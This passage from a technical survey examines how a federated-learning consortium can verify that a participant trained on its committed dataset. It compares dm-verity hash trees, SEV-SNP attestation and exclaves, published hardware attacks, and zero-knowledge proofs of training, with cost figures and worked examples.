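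The ignore_zero_blocks option skips a check safely. Where the hash tree indicates that a block should be all zeros, the kernel returns zeros without verifying what is on the disk, so the program still gets the committed data.

Even with the right options, the check can reliably detect changed data only if the kernel starts with the correct root hash. If B may supply the root itself, it can replace 500 scans, build a new tree and set up the virtual disk with the new root, and every read will succeed. The root therefore has to come from a source B cannot change, such as a start-up configuration that another component verifies before Linux starts.

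The kernel can also require a digital signature on the root and check it against a built-in list of trusted keys. The signing key must then belong to someone other than B, for example the consortium's registration office. B could still use last year's dataset, because its root may also have a valid signature. Someone therefore has to compare the root in use with the one B published for this training run. VerifiableFL leaves this to the auditor.

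### What the check costs

Guo and colleagues measured how much dm-verity slows a disk. They attached a disk protected by dm-verity to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The machine had 32 virtual processors, and the disk could deliver up to 200 megabytes per second. They used the benchmark program FIO to read the disk sequentially. For comparison, they ran the same test with an unprotected disk of the same type on an ordinary virtual machine.

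The protected disk delivered 62% less data per second. Guo and colleagues also report that latency, the time to complete a request, increased by 1.7 times the baseline, which makes it 2.7 times as long. This is probably the same slowdown measured differently, because a 62% drop in throughput means that each request takes about 2.6 times as long on average.

They attribute the loss to the hash checks and the extra reading, but their other figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. In a sequential read, the hash blocks add less than 1% to the data read. Hashing one gigabyte took 0.687 seconds in a separate test on a smaller confidential machine. Reading a gigabyte at 200 megabytes per second takes 5 seconds, so throughput would fall by about 12% even if the machine did all the hashing after the reading.

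The kernel hashes small blocks one at a time, which is less efficient than hashing a gigabyte at once. But the two set-ups also used different types of machine, and encrypted memory can slow disk access by itself. Testing an unprotected disk on the confidential machine would have separated the two effects. Without that test, the 62% is better read as the combined effect of dm-verity and the confidential machine.

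Training need not slow down nearly as much, because the program can load the next batch while the processor works on the current one. The disk slows training only if loading takes longer than computing. If the unprotected disk ran at its full 200 megabytes per second, the protected one ran at about 76. Hospital B's 5 gigabytes would then take 66 seconds to read instead of 25. If the computation for one pass over the data takes ten minutes, B will hardly notice. If it takes 40 seconds, the disk becomes the bottleneck and the pass lasts 66 seconds.

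The experiments of Guo and colleagues were far from that point. In one of them, each data provider trained VGG9, a small image-recognition network, on the equivalent of 50,000 tiny images, or about 154 megabytes uncompressed. At the speeds above, the slower disk adds 1.25 seconds to each full read. Rereading everything from the disk in each of the ten rounds would have added about 13 seconds to a job in which training alone took 4,641 seconds, and the page cache would have avoided most of these reads. VerifiableFL as a whole, including the parts unrelated to storage, reduced training throughput by less than 12%.

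These experiments provide little evidence about datasets that don't fit into memory, and the benchmark did not cover random reads, although training programs usually shuffle their records. For large scans, the order should make little difference, since one hash block covers 512 KiB of data and the lowest level of the tree for B's 5 gigabytes takes only 39 megabytes of memory. A huge table with small rows is harder, because each row may require reading both a data block and a hash block that is not in memory yet, which doubles the number of reads.

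### Whole-file checks in OpenFL

OpenFL, an open-source framework for federated learning, checks files instead of blocks. According to OpenFL's *Releases*, version 1.9 introduced verifiable datasets with optional integrity checks. A dataset can combine several sources, and *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources* (2025) lists local folders and Amazon and Microsoft cloud storage. These cloud services deliver files by name and have no disk blocks for dm-verity to check, so a hospital that keeps its scans there needs a file-level method.

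For local folders, OpenFL computes one hash per file, using SHA-384 by default, according to its *Class* page for LocalDataSource. It then combines the file hashes into a root hash. The *Class* page for VerifiableDatasetInfo, the component that stores this root hash, does not specify whether OpenFL builds a tree or simply hashes the list.

The documented methods include no inclusion proofs, so for users the root works like a flat hash either way. One method verifies the entire dataset against the root. Another verifies a single file against a hash of that file, which the caller must supply. With these methods, a checker who trusts only the root needs the hashes of all the other files to test one file. A list of 10,000 48-byte hashes takes up only 480 kilobytes, but an auditor would have to receive and store it.

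OpenFL can check a dataset before training and can also use the root hash to check individual items as a program loads them. Whether the check during loading is as strong as dm-verity depends on the loader. OpenFL has one function that hashes the file at a given path and another that reads it. If the loader calls one after the other, it reads the file twice, and B's storage could return the committed version the first time and an altered one the second time. The loader can avoid this by reading the file once, hashing those bytes, and using the same bytes for training.

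Such a loader is slow with very large files because it has to hash the whole file before the program can use a single record. OpenFL's root also needs to come from a source outside B's control, because the dataset description that contains the root can be stored as an ordinary text file, and anyone who can edit that file can replace the root.

### Evidence that the check ran

All of these checks run on Hospital B's own computers. The university receives a root hash and a local update, and both could look the same if no check had run. B could set up the virtual disk with the published root and the strictest options, but let the training program read from a different disk. It could also remove the comparison from the kernel, since Linux is open source and the change takes only a few lines. A log from B's machine would not prove that the checks ran, because B can write whatever it likes in the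 log.

The university therefore needs evidence from something B does not control. This evidence must show which kernel and training program ran, which options and root hash they used, and which disk the program read. One possible source is attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs a statement about the software it runs.

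## Can trusted hardware show that the committed data was the data used?

The processor signs an attestation with a key that the computer's owner should not be able to obtain. If Hospital B trains on a machine with this feature, the university can check which program B started without relying on B's word. But the program reads the scans only after the processor signs the attestation, so the attestation does not cover them. In VerifiableFL, the hardware signs again after every training step, and this signature covers both the root hash of the data and the resulting update.

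### What an attestation contains

AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, which runs a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory. It is meant to stop the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading that memory or changing it unnoticed. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a security processor on the chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report. A checker can trace the signature through AMD's certificates to values set in the chip during manufacturing. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so B can still stop the machine at any time.

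Rizzini and colleagues give the general form of an attestation:

m = H(code ‖ configuration ‖ initial state)

q = Sign(sk, m ‖ nonce ‖ ud)

Here m is the measurement and sk is the hardware's secret signing key. The nonce is a fresh value from the checker, which prevents B from reusing an old attestation, and ud is any data the running program adds. The university verifies the signature and compares m with the value it expects for the agreed software.

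A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it works as it should. A data loader that ignores every scan labelled "no tumour" will still match if the expected value was computed from that loader. Someone therefore has to read the training code and compute the expected value from the version they read.

### Why a statement at start-up says little about the data

The measurement m covers only what the machine loads at the start, and often only part of that. The survey *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) explains that on SEV-SNP the measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. Other components then have to measure the kernel and the training program. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measurement usually leaves out the dataset because it may not be available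 yet. *ExclaveFL* is the latest version of the VerifiableFL paper and renames the system.

B could put the root hash of its dataset into the start-up configuration, so that m covers it. The university would then know which dataset the machine was set up to read, but not whether a particular update came from that machine. The usual solution is an encrypted connection with a key authenticated by the attestation. The university treats everything it receives over this connection as output from the attested program.

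That key is in the virtual machine's memory. If B reads it, B can invent an update and send it over the connection, and the university will accept it. Memory encryption should prevent B from reading the key, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or power use.

### Exclaves

Guo and colleagues conclude that the evidence should not depend on any secret in the program's memory. They propose the exclave, an environment whose contents B can read but cannot change. B loses little privacy, because it already has its own scans and VerifiableFL assumes that all participants receive the final model. The only remaining secret is the attestation key, which stays in the security processor, where software cannot access it.

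AMD's current chips come close to this. A virtual machine can request a signed report from the security processor at any time, but it has to protect the request with keys in its own memory, and someone who read those keys could impersonate it. An exclave would instead write its requests to a memory page that only it and the security processor can access. AMD would have to change its firmware to allow this. The firmware already has a similar page, but the security processor writes to it only at start-up.

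### The signed record

VerifiableFL divides each round into tasks and runs each task in its own exclave. A hospital trains the model and then adds random noise to the update, a technique called differential privacy that limits what others can learn about single patients. The university averages the updates and produces the next shared model. After each task, the exclave creates a record with three parts:

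- the measurement of the code that ran
- the hashes of its inputs, which for training are the shared model and the root hash of the dataset
- the hashes of its outputs, such as the local update

The hardware signs a hash of the record together with the code measurement. One signature then covers both the dataset commitment and the update, which links them in a way that a commitment alone does not. If the hardware works as intended, B cannot attach the root of its registered dataset to an update trained on other data.

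The exclave reads the scans from a dm-verity disk and can copy that disk's root hash into the record, so it does not have to hash the dataset again. The training code is on another dm-verity disk, whose root hash serves as the code measurement.

The record identifies the disk but does not list the scans that the program read from it. The code determines whether the program trained on all of them, so the auditor has to know what the measured code does.

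Nvidia's NVFlare, the federated learning software that schedules tasks and transfers models, runs outside the exclaves. The auditor does not need to trust it, because if NVFlare altered a model in transit, the model would no longer match the hash in the record of the task that produced it.

### Two hospitals and two rounds

An auditor joins the records into a graph. Each record v is a node with inputs v.in, code v.code and outputs v.out. An edge leads from record y back to record x if x produced something that y used:

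y.in ∩ x.out ≠ ∅

The auditor can start at the released model and follow the edges back to the beginning.

Suppose only Hospitals A and B take part, for two rounds. To keep the graph small, we leave out the noise and treat the university's work as one task per round. All hashes have two characters. Before training, A published the root a7 and B published b3. After the first round, B relabels some of its tumours, builds a new hash tree with the root c9 and trains on the relabelled data.

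| Record | Task | Models or updates used | Dataset root | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trains, round 1 | 10 | a7 | 21 |
| 2 | B trains, round 1 | 10 | b3 | 34 |
| 3 | University averages, round 1 | 21, 34 | – | 45 |
| 4 | A trains, round 2 | 45 | a7 | 52 |
| 5 | B trains, round 2 | 45 | c9 | 68 |
| 6 | University averages, round 2 | 52, 68 | – | 73 |

Traced back from the released model, 73, the graph looks like this:

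```
73 ── record 6 ─┬─ 52 ── record 4 [a7] ─┬─ 45 ── record 3 ─┬─ 21 ── record 1 [a7] ── 10
                └─ 68 ── record 5 [c9] ─┘                  └─ 34 ── record 2 [b3] ── 10
```

The auditor verifies the six signatures and discards any record that fails. It then draws the edges, compares each code measurement with the list of approved programs, and checks that each hospital contributed once per round. These checks all pass here. The swap breaks no edge because no recorded task produced the datasets, so no edge connects to their roots. The auditor finds the swap by comparing B's dataset roots, which are b3 in record 2 and c9 in record 5. An audit program that tested only whether the graph was complete would miss it.

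B's other options also fail. If B changes c9 to b3 in record 5, the signature no longer matches and the auditor discards the record, so update 68 has no recorded origin. The same is true if B trains on an ordinary computer and submits the result without a record.

B could also use the relabelled data in both rounds, in which case both roots would be c9. The auditor therefore has to compare the roots with the published commitment, b3, and not just with each other.

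The auditor also cannot tell from a changed root what B did. B may have relabelled 500 tumours or copied the same files to a new disk with a new salt. To clear itself, B would have to open both versions to someone it trusts with the scans.

The graph also reveals cheating by the university. If the university leaves out B's update in round 2, record 6 has no edge to record 5. If it sends the two hospitals different models after round 1, records 4 and 5 have different inputs.

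### What the system costs

Guo and colleagues tested a prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud with four data providers and one server. They trained six models for ten rounds each, adding noise after every round. The two GPT-2 models ran on Nvidia H100 graphics processors and were trained on Wikipedia text. The other four models ran on ordinary processors. Two were BERT models trained on 793 medical abstracts with disease names marked, and two were image networks trained on tiny pictures.

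The table gives the loss of training speed relative to NVFlare on unprotected machines. For comparison, the last column shows NVFlare in confidential virtual machines, without a record for each task.

| Model | Parameters | VerifiableFL | NVFlare in confidential machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileBERT | 25 million | 5% | 4% |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 6% | 1% |
| BERT | 110 million | 8–9% | 4% |
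| VGG9 | not given | 9% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | just under 10% | 4% |
| LeNet | not given | 11% | 7% |

The range for BERT reflects different versions of the paper. LeNet has the highest relative overhead because the model is so small that it trains quickly, which makes the fixed overhead a larger share of the total. Excluding this overhead for protected memory, the records and the separate exclaves account for between one and about six percentage points.

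The signatures add almost no time, since creating and signing a report took 4 milliseconds. GPT-2's weights take up about 0.5 GB at four bytes each, and hashing takes 687 milliseconds per gigabyte. Hashing the model before and after training therefore takes about 0.7 seconds per round, or 7 seconds over ten rounds in a job of more than three hours. Moving models between exclaves takes longer. Each exclave needs its own virtual machine, and NVFlare's scheduling and data transfer made up 17% of the time for GPT-2.

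Rizzini and colleagues list 866 seconds per round as the time needed to prove correct training. That is a tenth of the 8,659 seconds that the GPT-2 training exclaves ran in total, so it seems to be the time for the training itself. A hospital training without any protection would need most of that time too.

Auditing takes little computing time. For 100 data providers and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary virtual machine with four processors verified the signatures in 17.4 seconds and built the graph in 1.8 seconds. The records took up 162 MB. Guo and colleagues generated them artificially, which is reasonable for measuring speed. These times do not include reading the training code, which takes a person much longer.

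The six questions in the evaluation all concern speed, scaling or storage. It did not test whether an auditor would catch a cheating hospital, so that claim rests on the design and the hardware. The models are also small by current standards, and all the machines were in one company's cloud. Hospitals with slower connections would probably lose more time to data transfer.

### Running the training several times

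Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that at least one execution of the code turned given inputs into given outputs, which does not prove that there was only one execution. B could train 20 times from the same shared model on the same committed scans. Because training usually shuffles the data at random, B would get 20 different updates, each with a valid record. It could then submit the update it liked best and delete the records of the other 19.

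The auditor would not notice if the records of the 19 rejected updates were missing. Nobody used those updates, so the graph would have no missing edge. Guo and colleagues argue that missing records cause inconsistencies in the graph, but this is true only if another task used the output.

B gains more when the runs differ more. Suppose B wants the model to overlook a certain kind of tumour, and the strength of this effect is normally distributed across runs. The best of 20 runs is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above. For GPT-2, 20 runs would take almost five hours per round on one machine, so a deadline for each round would limit B further. Picking the best run is a much weaker attack than changing the data, but it is still a gap because B's update is no longer a typical result of the agreed procedure.

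Repeating only the noise task is faster, since it took about 118 seconds per round for GPT-2, compared with 866 for training. B could keep drawing noise until a draw pushed the update in a direction that suited B, and every draw would again have a valid record.

A fresh nonce in each round does not prevent this, since all 20 runs can include the same nonce. A better remedy would be to take the random choices away from B by having the training program derive its random seed, the number that determines the shuffling, from the hash of the shared model. Every run in a round would then use the same order of scans.

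The noise needs a different rule, because anyone who knew the seed could compute the noise and subtract it from the update. Rizzini and colleagues mention designs in which participants commit to random seeds in advance. B could commit to a secret seed when it registers its dataset, and the program could combine this seed with the hash of the shared model in every round. B could still choose among slightly different results, because parallel processors can round differently from run to run even with the same seed.

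The university's averaging involves no random choices, so repeating it gives a different result only if the inputs are different, and the records would show that difference.

### The prototype still has a secret

Only AMD can make the firmware change that exclaves need, so Guo and colleagues imitated the security processor with a virtual TPM, software that signs measurements as a security chip would. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine at the highest privilege level, while the training program runs at a lower one. The training program writes the hash of its record to a shared memory page. The virtual TPM adds this hash to its measurements, signs them and returns the result. AMD's security processor attests to the virtual TPM's key when the machine starts.

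This arrangement protects the key from the training program. But the key belongs to software inside the virtual machine, so the prototype depends on keeping a secret there, which exclaves are supposed to avoid. If B reads the key through a side channel, it can sign any record, including one that combines the root b3 with an invented update.

Guo and colleagues call the prototype's guarantees slightly weaker. That seems too mild, because resistance to such leaks is the main advantage of an exclave over an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The performance results should apply better to a true exclave, which would hardly be slower, because fetching a signed report from AMD's real security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

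### Attacks on the hardware

Even a true exclave depends on the chip to prevent B from changing the exclave's memory while it runs and from signing with the chip's key. Researchers have broken both protections on SEV-SNP since the autumn of 2025.

SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes a flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich used to overcome the integrity protection. AMD confirmed in October 2025 that an administrator could exploit it, and Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists three affected generations of server processors and gives firmware updates as the remedy. Another flaw, StackWarp, followed in January 2026. One of its discoverers told The Hacker News (2026) that operators should install the available updates and, on sensitive machines, consider switching off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

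*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker using only software could read and write a protected machine's memory and forge attestation reports. With this access, Hospital B could change labels in memory after dm-verity had checked them, and the record would still contain the root b3.

AMD had fixed this flaw in its main server processors by December 2025, before it published the details. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version to accept for each processor series. An auditor can enforce that minimum because the attestation includes the firmware version. AMD's chips derive the signing key from a built-in secret and the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should be unable to sign an attestation that reports a newer version.

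Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this safeguard on the EPYC Milan generation. They extracted the chip's built-in secret using only software. Anyone who has that secret can forge valid reports for any firmware version, so requiring newer firmware doesn't stop them. VerifiableFL's experiments without graphics processors ran on EPYC 7763v chips, which belong to this generation.

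The attack also undermines an assumption behind exclaves. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who physically extract keys from the security processor, because extraction is expensive and requires expertise, but Shen and Qin did not need physical access. They informed AMD, which acknowledged the first part of the attack and issued a security brief in May 2026.

In the same month, AMD (2026) disclosed another flaw, which might let an administrator run code on the security processor, and provided mitigations. In September, The Hacker News (2026) described DDRop, a hardware attack that breaks the memory protection of both AMD's and Intel's technology. It also reported two further SEV-SNP flaws, Mior and Skyfall. AMD released the first fixes for these two in August and planned more for November and December.

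Exclaves do not protect against most of these attacks. They remove the need to keep the program's memory secret, which helps against side channels, but they rely on the integrity of that memory as much as any confidential virtual machine does.

Who owns the machine matters as much as the firmware. SEV-SNP was built for customers who rent a virtual machine and do not trust the server operator's software. In a hospital consortium, the hospital under suspicion may own the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes an attack that requires access to the motherboard. AMD does not plan to fix it because its threat model excludes such attacks. AMD did add protection against another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although this policy does not require it to do so.

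A consortium could therefore require its members to train on rented cloud machines. Hospital B would then have neither physical access to the machines nor control of the hypervisor, so most of the attacks above would need the cloud company's help. But patient scans would leave the hospital's premises, which the consortium may have wanted to avoid.

Signed records also become less reliable with age. If someone extracts a chip's secret in 2027, they can produce records that appear to come from a training run in 2026. The hospitals can guard against this by publishing a hash of each record in an append-only log as soon as the task ends, so that nobody can add records to an old run. The log does not help if B already had the secret at the time. Rizzini and colleagues add that long-term audits depend on certificates and services that the chip maker has to maintain. An auditor who does not want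 to rely on the chip maker needs evidence based only on mathematics.

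## Can a cryptographic proof link training to the committed data?

With a zero-knowledge proof, Hospital B can convince the university that an update came from its committed scans without revealing the scans or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. However, generating the proof takes a lot of computing time. By late 2026, researchers had built such proofs for small image networks and for light fine-tuning of language models, but proving the full training of a large language model remained impractical.

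### How a proof can be both convincing and secret

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, here Hospital B, and a verifier, such as the university or an auditor. Both know a public statement, and B also knows the witness, the secret values that make the statement true. A proof system needs three properties. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

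To prove a computation, B first writes it as equations. The toy model from the first section has a single weight w, and one training step with a step size of 1 comes down to four equations:

a = w·x

e = a − y

g = e·x

w′ = w − g

With w = 1 and the record x = 2, y = 3, the values are a = 2, e = −1, g = −2 and w′ = 3. The record x = 1, y = 3 gives the same w′, but a proof can rule it out if further equations require x and y to match B's commitment.

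The verifier has to check the equations without seeing the values, so B encodes the values as polynomials and commits to them. If any equation is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The verifier picks a random point and asks B to open the polynomials there. With a million equations and about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, a false proof passes with probability about 2⁻²³⁵. Random masks on the polynomials keep the opened values from revealing anything about the scans.

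B can also derive the random point by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a method known as Fiat–Shamir. Any change to the commitments changes the point, so B cannot aim for a convenient one. The proof then requires no exchange of messages, and an auditor can check it years later.

### The statement for one round

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define a proof of training for XGBoost, a method that builds a model out of many decision trees. The public statement consists of a commitment to the dataset and a commitment to the model. The prover shows that it can open both and that the model is what the training algorithm produces from the dataset. In a federated round, this becomes:

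| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Public | root hash c, shared model W, random seed s, local update u |
| Secret | dataset D and its salts |
| Conditions | D and its salts give the root c, and Train(W, D, s) = u |

If the consortium wants to keep the update secret too, B can publish a commitment to u instead.

Melissaris and colleagues require knowledge soundness, which means that B can produce a valid proof only if it knows a dataset that fits the root. Proving that such a dataset exists would not be enough, because a root is only 256 bits long, so almost any root, even one B made up, has some dataset that fits it.

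### Rounding and overflow

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, whose results can vary slightly with hardware and software. Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime. Designers therefore switch to fixed-point numbers, storing 7.3 as 73 with a scale of 10, and divide by the scale after each multiplication. Melissaris and colleagues built a fixed-point version of XGBoost that stayed within 1% of the standard version's accuracy.

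The division step can let B cheat. Suppose the prime is 97 and B has to divide 73 by 10. B supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the proof checks that 10q + r = 73. The correct answer is q = 7 and r = 3, but q = 50 and r = 58 also pass modulo 97, because 558 = 5 × 97 + 73. B could then continue its calculation with 50 instead of 7. The proof must limit the quotient as well as the remainder, because limiting only the remainder to 0–9 still allows q = 17 and r = 0, which give 170 = 97 + 73.

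Real systems use much larger primes but have the same problem. Melissaris and colleagues add range checks for division, comparison and rounding, and warn that the weakness affects proofs for machine learning in general. An auditor therefore has to examine the equations as closely as they would examine the training code in an attested system.

### Inclusion proofs inside the proof

If B uses only a batch of scans in a training step, it has to show that each scan belongs under the root. B proves that it has carried out the inclusion check correctly while keeping the scan, its position and the sibling hashes secret. With ordinary inclusion proofs, the verifier would need the scans or at least their hashes.

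At each level, the equations contain a secret bit b from the record's position. The condition b·(1 − b) = 0 ensures that b is either 0 or 1, and two more equations put the hashes in the right order:

left = current + b·(sibling − current)

right = sibling + b·(current − sibling)

The current hash goes on the left when b = 0 and on the right when b = 1, with the sibling on the other side. Further equations compute the parent from these two values, and the last parent must equal the public root. The verifier learns that B used a committed record but not which one.

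SHA-256 takes a lot of computation to prove because it shuffles and combines single bits. B has to split each number into bits and write equations for every operation on them. For example, XOR, which gives 1 if two bits p and q differ, becomes p + q − 2pq. Each 64-byte block of input requires roughly 25,000 multiplications. Each parent takes two blocks, since the two child hashes fill one and SHA-256 adds padding, so a path of 20 levels takes about a million multiplications. Hashing a 500-kilobyte scan into its leaf takes nearly 200 million, so for scans, hashing the record takes far more work than the path.

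Designers often replace SHA-256 with a hash function made for this arithmetic. Poseidon, for example, mostly adds numbers and raises them to a small power such as the fifth, which takes three multiplications. It can hash about the same amount of data with a few hundred multiplications. Akgül and colleagues choose Poseidon or the similar function Rescue to avoid splitting numbers into bits.

However, cryptographers have studied these functions for much less time than SHA-256. The functions also produce different roots from SHA-256. If Hospital B has registered the SHA-256 root of its dm-verity disk, a proof based on Poseidon needs a second root, and someone has to verify that both roots cover the same data. Proving this for B's 5 gigabytes would take about two trillion multiplications for the SHA-256 root alone. A consortium should therefore choose its proof system before members register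 their datasets.

### Commitments without a hash tree

Some systems do not use a hash tree for the data at all. *zkDL* (2023), an early proof system for deep learning, commits to the training data, the labels and the initial weights with Pedersen commitments. For numbers d₁ to dₙ and a random value r, such a commitment has the form

C = d₁·G₁ + d₂·G₂ + … + dₙ·Gₙ + r·K

where the G's and K are fixed points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added but not feasibly divided. The sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of their contents, which suits proofs about additions and matrix products. KZG, another commitment of this family, has very short openings. Akgül and colleagues note that it makes checks on quotas compact but requires special public parameters that someone has to generate in advance.

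Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments on one block of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Switching to the hash-based commitment reduced proving time from about 14 seconds to 9.3 and verification time from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but increased the proof size from under 1 megabyte to 6.56. The two versions also used different number systems, so the commitment explains only part of the difference. Hash-based commitments also suit records that must last for decades, because they probably resist quantum computers, which would break elliptic-curve ones.

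### Falafel and its trusted auditor

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of training designed specifically for federated learning with a central server. The proof covers the local training and the server's update of the shared model, so an outsider can check the chain from the datasets to the final model. The local datasets and intermediate local models stay secret.

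Falafel consists of separate proofs joined by commitments. One proof can show that local training produced the value in a commitment, and the next can take that commitment as its input. This makes it possible to replace one proof without redesigning the rest, and to compute many parts in parallel.

Falafel takes roughly 150 seconds to prove one training round of LeNet, a small image network. The proof is 70 kilobytes, 10 to 15 times smaller than in earlier systems with similar proving times. Proving 100 rounds one after another would take just over four hours, and the proofs would total 7 megabytes. That is acceptable for a hospital consortium, but LeNet is much smaller than the networks hospitals use for scans.

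Bontekoe and colleagues also avoid arithmetic hash functions in the Fiat–Shamir step and rely only on well-understood cryptographic assumptions.

A cryptographic proof cannot establish that a scan shows a real patient, so Falafel adds a trusted auditor to check that the input data is authentic. The medical authority that signs records in Zhang and Muhr's design has a similar role. Falafel removes the need to trust a chip maker but still needs a trustworthy institution to examine the data.

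### Which records go into a batch

Hospital B could prove that every batch came from its committed dataset and still train on only 2,000 of its 10,000 scans. The proof must also cover how B selects the batches. Akgül and colleagues include this in their protocol for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further for a particular purpose.

Before training, the trainer publishes the root of the hash tree over its examples, a hash of the initial model, and a hash of the rules, which include the learning rate and the method of selecting batches. Each step's proof shows that the batch belongs to the dataset and that the update follows the rules. It also links the hash of the model before the step to the hash afterwards, so the trainer cannot skip or reorder steps. The trainer then merges the proofs by proving that it has verified them, repeating this until one proof covers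 the whole run. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds.

The sampler, which selects batches, has two modes. In public mode, a seed and the step number determine the record numbers, and anyone can recompute them. In private mode, the trainer draws the record numbers inside the proof and reveals only that they belong to the committed dataset. Private mode raised the proving time from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds per step. An adversary trained to guess whether a given example was in a hidden batch did no better than chance.

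If Hospital B knows the seed before it publishes its root, it can arrange its scans so that the sampler favours certain ones. In private mode, B could also try many secret random values and keep the best run, as with repeated runs on trusted hardware. The university can prevent both by waiting until B has committed to its dataset and a secret value, then announcing a random value that B must combine with its secret one.

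The protocol also enforces quotas on categories of data. For each step t, a list eₜ marks the selected records with 1 and all others with 0. A table M assigns the records to categories, and γ contains the maximum for each category. Over a full pass through the data, the proof must satisfy

Σ M·eₜ ≤ γ

In the hash tree example, records 2, 5 and 7 of the eight have the label "tumour". If the first batch contains records 2 and 6 and the second contains records 5 and 7, the total is three tumours and one healthy scan. With a maximum of two per category, B cannot produce a valid proof. Because the number of draws is fixed at four, the maximums also guarantee at least two from each category.

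Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate in some runs, and the proofs failed at once. But the protocol accepts any new weight within a tolerance that allows for fixed-point rounding and simplified functions. A dishonest trainer could push weights in a chosen direction by slightly less than this tolerance at every step, and over thousands of steps the shifts could add up. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee, but their experiments did not include such an attack.

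### VPFL proves inclusion but not use

*VPFL* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a much less demanding approach. The system has a public bulletin board and combines hash trees with range proofs, which show that a secret number lies between two limits. According to Rizzini and colleagues, it proves that records belong to the committed dataset, that each weight in a local update lies within a set range, and that the server added the updates correctly.

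None of these proofs connects the update to the records, so Hospital B could pass every check with random weights in the permitted range. The proofs are also fast because they leave out the training. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Rizzini and colleagues report proving times of 26 milliseconds for data inclusion and 92 milliseconds for the range of the weights. Falafel's 150 seconds for LeNet come from a different machine and network, but proving the training itself must account for most of the roughly thousandfold gap.

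### Commitments in secure multiparty computation

Organisations can also train a model together without any of them training locally. In secure multiparty computation, each organisation splits its data into random-looking shares and distributes them among several computers. For example, it could split the number 7 into 15, −20 and 12, which add up to 7. The computers calculate with the shares and can't see the data unless enough of them collude.

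A hospital could train a model on one dataset and enter a cleaner one when someone later audits the model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that prevents this with receipts. During training, Arc creates a short receipt that links the model to the data each party supplied. When a client later requests a prediction, Arc adds the client's input and the result to the receipt. If the client asks for an audit, the computers first check that everyone has entered the original data and model.

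The computers could check a dataset by hashing it jointly, but SHA-256 is as awkward to compute on shares as it is in a proof. Polynomials are better suited. We can treat a dataset of the numbers 5 and 2 as the polynomial 5 + 2z. At the random point z = 10 it equals 25, and in a large number system a different dataset will almost certainly give another value. Each computer can evaluate the polynomial on its own shares, and the results add up to the original polynomial's value. The computers then compare this value with an opening of the commitment. Lycklama and colleagues report that their consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster than approaches based on hashing or on additive commitments such as Pedersen's, and needs up to a million times less data.

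Arc requires at least one computing party in each secure phase to be honest, and some of the faster protocols it supports require an honest majority. Four hospitals that each run one computer might accept this, but they would have to move all of the training into the joint computation, whereas in federated learning each hospital trains on its own machine.

### How large a model can be

Proofs of training have become much more capable in a few years. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) formulated the concept and found that general-purpose proof systems would be far too slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) presented Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes per training step for the image network VGG-11. At that speed, Hospital B would need six and a half days to train such a network for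 one pass through 10,000 scans in batches of 16.

For language models, researchers reduce the work with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. In a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, matrices of rank 8 contain 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves every phase of a LoRA training step, from the model's calculation through the gradients to the update. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds per step on one graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 3,000 steps would take four to nine days for training that would take 6 to 12 minutes.

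Akgül and colleagues report only 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16. Xia and colleagues point out that the Akgül paper does not give the model's size, so these times cannot show that the protocol is faster than *VeriLoRA*.

Memory is another limit. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, and one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of them. They fit on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text needed 45 gigabytes, more than a 40-gigabyte card holds, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card.

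Longer inputs also increase proving time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the text's length, but opening those to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. High-resolution scans would probably have a similar effect. Verification in *VeriLoRA* took 14% to 31% as long as proving, so an auditor of a long run would also need days of computing.

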